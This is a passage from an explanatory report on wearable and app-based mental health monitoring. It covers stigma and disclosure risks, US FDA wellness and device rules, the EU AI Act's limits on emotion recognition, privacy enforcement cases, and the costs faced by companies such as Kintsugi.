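People who fear disclosure could plausibly avoid monitoring too. Monitoring creates a record that others could find, even when the person has avoided treatment in order not to have one. The German question about stigma concerned what people would think "if they found out I was in treatment", and disclosure was also the main worry in Clement and colleagues' review. In Nepal, 32.3% of people worried about what their family would think, say or do, and 17.7% thought care might harm their chances when applying for jobs. School monitoring has already exposed private information to families and staff.

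Other evidence points the other way. Only 3% of people in Nepal called the worry about jobs a major barrier, and only 4% minded at all about having a mental health problem on their medical records. Most MMGuardian parents thought the alert had improved their relationship with their child. A stress score on a watch that millions of people wear does not show that the wearer has a diagnosis, and if only the wearer sees the score, no one else can think less of them for it.

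The risk therefore depends on who receives the reading and how it is labelled. Sharing it with a parent or employer informs the people users were trying to keep it from. Even a private message could do harm if the word "depression" makes people think less of themselves, though the word could also help if it gives them a reason to seek care. Researchers could test this by sending some flagged users a plain description, such as "you have been sleeping less than usual", and others the same description with the label added, then comparing how ashamed they felt and how many sought help.

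## What makers must prove and what they may do with the data

In the United States, a company does not have to run a trial before selling a watch marketed for managing stress. Software marketed for detecting or treating depression is a medical device, and its maker normally has to give the regulator evidence before selling it. The European Union bans some uses of software that infers emotions, however accurate the software is.

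### Wellness claims and medical claims

In 2016, Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle from the legal definition of a medical device, as long as the software is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this exemption in *General Wellness* (2026), guidance it revised in January. The agency also doesn't enforce its device rules for some products that do meet the definition, provided that they make only wellness claims and pose little risk. Products that pierce the skin or use lasers, for example, don't qualify.

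| What the maker claims or the product does | General wellness? |
|---|---|
| Promotes relaxation or helps manage stress | Yes |
| Tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety" as part of a healthy lifestyle | Yes |
| Tells the wearer that seeing a health professional may be helpful, without naming a condition | Yes |
| Sends alerts that name a specific disease | No |
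| Helps treat an anxiety disorder | No |

A company could move a sleep tracker from the second row to the last without changing its code. To make the second claim, the company needs general acceptance, for instance in published research, that a healthy lifestyle helps people live with anxiety, but it doesn't have to show that its own product helps anyone. The FDA notes that coverage by the guidance doesn't show that a product is safe or effective.

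The 2026 revision lets wearables show HRV as a wellness measure. Among other conditions, the maker must validate any value that mimics a clinical one, such as blood pressure. A stress score from 0 to 100 has no clinical counterpart, so this condition doesn't seem to require makers to check that the score matches stress. An estimated PHQ-9 score would need validation, and displaying the usual cut-off of 10 would probably make the product a medical device, because wellness products can't refer to diagnostic thresholds. The rules therefore discourage makers from showing the kind of number that researchers could most easily check.

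Lawyers disagree about how much the revision changed. McGuireWoods' *FDA Says More Wearable Devices Qualify for General Wellness Exception* describes a material expansion of the features that can avoid regulation, while Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* describes more flexibility in some areas but no wholesale change.

The exemption is based on the judgement that wrong readings do little harm. In an example about software that records exercise, the FDA accepts that monitoring carries risks "such as inaccuracy" but doesn't count them as a safety risk if the maker avoids medical claims. The experiments with false feedback give some reason to doubt this for mood, though they don't show how much harm ordinary users suffer. Because of the exemption, makers of consumer tools have no legal reason to run an outcome trial, and they have a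 commercial reason not to, since it might find no benefit.

### What the FDA's advisers wanted to see

A company that wants to make a medical claim for a new kind of device often applies through the FDA's De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent already on the market. In November 2025, the agency asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what evidence it should expect from mental health devices built on generative AI, which produces text or speech. The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that treats major depression, and its chair, Ami Bhatt, excluded general-purpose AI tools. The discussion is still relevant to passive monitoring because the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) mentions that generative AI mental health devices might also analyse a patient's voice, facial expressions or physical activity.

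Committee members thought that a prescription chatbot could widen access to treatment. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), they wanted trials to use a stronger comparison than a waiting list and to include the kinds of people who would use the device. They also wanted trials to measure everyday functioning as well as PHQ-9 scores, and to count how often the software missed a safety problem. The Companion trial, which had 53 patients in its analysis and no published results on functioning, would have fallen well short of what they wanted.

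The FDA then asked about selling the device without a prescription. One version would diagnose and treat depression in people who had never seen a clinician, as some supporters of wide monitoring hope to do. The committee considered this far riskier. Diagnosis involves ruling out other illnesses and detecting suicidal thoughts, and members judged that current AI could do neither reliably. They wanted extensive randomised trials, close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, and a way to stop the software when it was uncertain. They set an even higher standard for children.

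The FDA doesn't have to follow this advice and has not yet turned it into rules. In September 2026, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 authorisations of AI-enabled devices, none for a generative AI mental health product, in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a tracker on a wellness app's website. According to Moen, the agency plans guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments but has set no date. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in all medical devices. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

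One proposal in the paper is to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach but suggests refinements. A prompt to breathe slowly would rank low on seriousness even though no clinician approves it, while an app that diagnosed depression and began treatment on its own would rank high on both measures.

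### Emotion recognition under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data on their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. It bans software that infers emotions in workplaces and in education. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers banned it because it is unreliable and because employees and students are in a weak position to refuse it. The second reason would apply even if the software were accurate.

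There is an exception for medical and safety uses, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets it narrowly in its non-binding guidelines. Therapeutic tools qualify only if they are certified medical devices, and general monitoring for stress or burnout doesn't qualify. Under the draft guidelines, software meant to detect depression at work was also banned (Lewis Silkin, 2025). An employer therefore can't give staff watches to find out who is burning out, even to help them.

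It is less clear which products count as inferring emotions. The Act's list of emotions includes sadness and anger but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines distinguish emotion from mood. Garmin could argue that its stress score describes the nervous system rather than an emotion. However, the Commission kept stress monitoring out of the medical exception, which would have been unnecessary if it thought the ban could not apply. The guidelines exclude emotions inferred from written text, so software such as Gaggle, which scans what students write, seems to fall outside the ban.

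Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems will have to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight, but they won't have to show that users end up better off.

Organisations that use emotion recognition must also tell people about it, no later than when they are first exposed to it. Addleshaw Goddard explains that this applies whether the software works live or analyses recordings later. The duty falls on professional users, such as a clinic or an insurer that analyses callers' voices. It adds little for people who bought their own watch, because they already know that it estimates stress, though they probably don't know how often it is wrong.

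In 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply that August. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the Council of the EU, gives the new dates, which are now law, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duty to inform people took effect on schedule, according to Morgan Lewis (2026).

| Rule | In force from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
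| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is in use | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for stand-alone systems, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk requirements for AI built into regulated products, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

### Britain and the American states

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published guidance in 2025 to help makers work out whether a digital mental health tool is a medical device. As in the United States, the answer depends heavily on the maker's stated purpose and on what the software does.

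Some American states also regulate therapists' use of AI. A 2025 Illinois law forbids licensed therapists to let AI detect clients' emotions or mental states. That would rule out a mood estimate on a therapist's dashboard, but probably not the charts of sleep and walking that Torous's clinic discusses with patients, because people interpret those. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published advice for therapists on using AI responsibly, *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025).

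### Who may use the data

The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health care providers, insurers and the companies that work for them. It generally doesn't cover a company that sells a watch or an app directly to the public, so the same sleep record can have strong legal protection on a clinic's computer and much less in an app.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has filled part of this gap. In 2023, it accused the online therapy company BetterHelp of sharing customers' email addresses and answers to health questions with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising, after promising to keep them private. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising. In 2024, the telehealth company Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million over similar accusations involving data on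 nearly 3.2 million people.

Neither case involved sensor data, but a company that sells stress scores and breaks its promises could face the same charge. A company that discloses the sharing in a privacy policy few people read is harder to act against. The FTC also acted only after the data had reached advertisers.

In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken EU privacy law by using AI to detect emotions in recorded voices, including those of its employees. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority fined the bank and ordered it to stop analysing emotions.

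Users who think a device has misjudged their mood have few good remedies. In the EU, they can ask the company for a copy of their data and ask it to correct or delete the data, and Californians have similar rights. But the right to correct data works best for facts such as a date of birth. If a user objects that she felt calm when her watch showed a stress score of 80, the maker can reply that the score describes her heart. Deleting the score also doesn't undo anything a school or parent has already done because of it. In EmBot, the app that experts tried, the user can reject a reading before the conversation starts, which is far quicker than a legal request. With an ordinary watch, users can turn off the stress feature or ignore it.

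### Companies that tried to sell to clinics

Kintsugi, a company in Berkeley, California, spent years trying to get the FDA to authorize software that looked for signs of depression and anxiety in 20 seconds of speech. Its main study compared the software's results with a structured interview by a clinician, which is a better standard than a questionnaire. The study by Mazur and colleagues described earlier also tested this software, and its researchers included Kintsugi staff. Failory's *4 years in limbo* puts the software's overall sensitivity for depression at about 71% and its specificity at about 74%. Among 10,000 people of whom 500 were depressed, it would flag 355 of them and 2,470 others, so about 13% of its alerts would be right. The figure for the PHQ-9 would be 23%, although the voice test requires less effort from the patient.

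Kintsugi's founder, Grace Chang, told the FDA's committee about the long wait for decisions and the uncertainty over who would pay for such a test. Three months later, the company closed. According to Failory, it had raised $28 million, spent more than $16 million of that on the FDA process, and needed another $1 million to $4 million to finish. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that advises on such applications, reports that Kintsugi dealt with the agency for four years and never filed its De Novo request. In *Kintsugi’s Next Chapter*, Chang blamed timing, luck and a distressed market, and released the company's research for anyone to use. The Verge's *It’s not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* suggests that parts of the technology may end up being used to detect faked audio.

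The closure shows how much proof can cost a small company, but not whether the test deserved approval, because the FDA never ruled on it. By Failory's figures, the whole process would have cost at least $17 million to $20 million. A company that put its chance of success at 50% would need the medical claim to bring in at least $34 million to $40 million in extra profit to break even. It could sell a "stress" feature without that expense.

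Mindstrong, which looked for signs of mental illness in how people typed and tapped on their phones, raised about $160 million but moved into online therapy and closed in 2023. Only one small randomised trial supported CompanionMx's app. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations is more plausible than the one in that trial, and a study would need about 175 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

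Approval does not guarantee customers either. Pear Therapeutics had three FDA-authorised treatment apps for addiction and insomnia when it filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Bradley Karlin, of the US health research agency ARPA-H, told the committee that insurers want evidence from ordinary use as well as trials, and that most digital tools lose their users quickly.

### Proof before sale or afterwards

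At the November meeting, Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen argued for rigorous trials before sale. He said the FDA too often approves products first and looks for problems later, and warned that companies might use an authorisation to defend themselves when customers are harmed. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, objected to separating wellness from medicine, because a user's mild problem can quickly become a crisis. She also doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed a warning label.

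On the other side, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot for stress and relationship problems, told the committee that existing rules deal with the main risks of wellness products. The head of a small software company asked for a cheaper and more predictable route to approval. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay useful tools or put off investors.

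Current rules demand proof from a company that says it wants to detect depression, but almost none from one that sells similar sensing as stress management. If companies that want to detect depression can't afford medical approval, the public is left with wellness products, whose makers don't have to publish error rates. But making approval easier would not, by itself, get wellness products tested.

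Some speakers proposed making wellness companies disclose more. Andy Molnar, who works on digital health policy, wanted labels that state a tool's purpose, evidence and limits, with more detail where the risk is higher. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association asked for a public list of mental health tools that the FDA has cleared. A label could also show how well a score matches what new users report, measured as Siepe and colleagues did for Garmin's watch. Such a study costs far less than an outcome trial because it needs no comparison group or year of follow-up. It would show if a stress score barely tracks stress, but not whether an accurate score helps users.

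The FDA also has a pilot called TEMPO, which lets selected makers supply devices before full authorisation while they collect data on how well the devices work. Depression and anxiety make up one of its four areas, according to Moen, and the devices must be for use alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises. That requirement makes early sale easier to defend, but it also means the pilot will provide little evidence about people who have no clinician.
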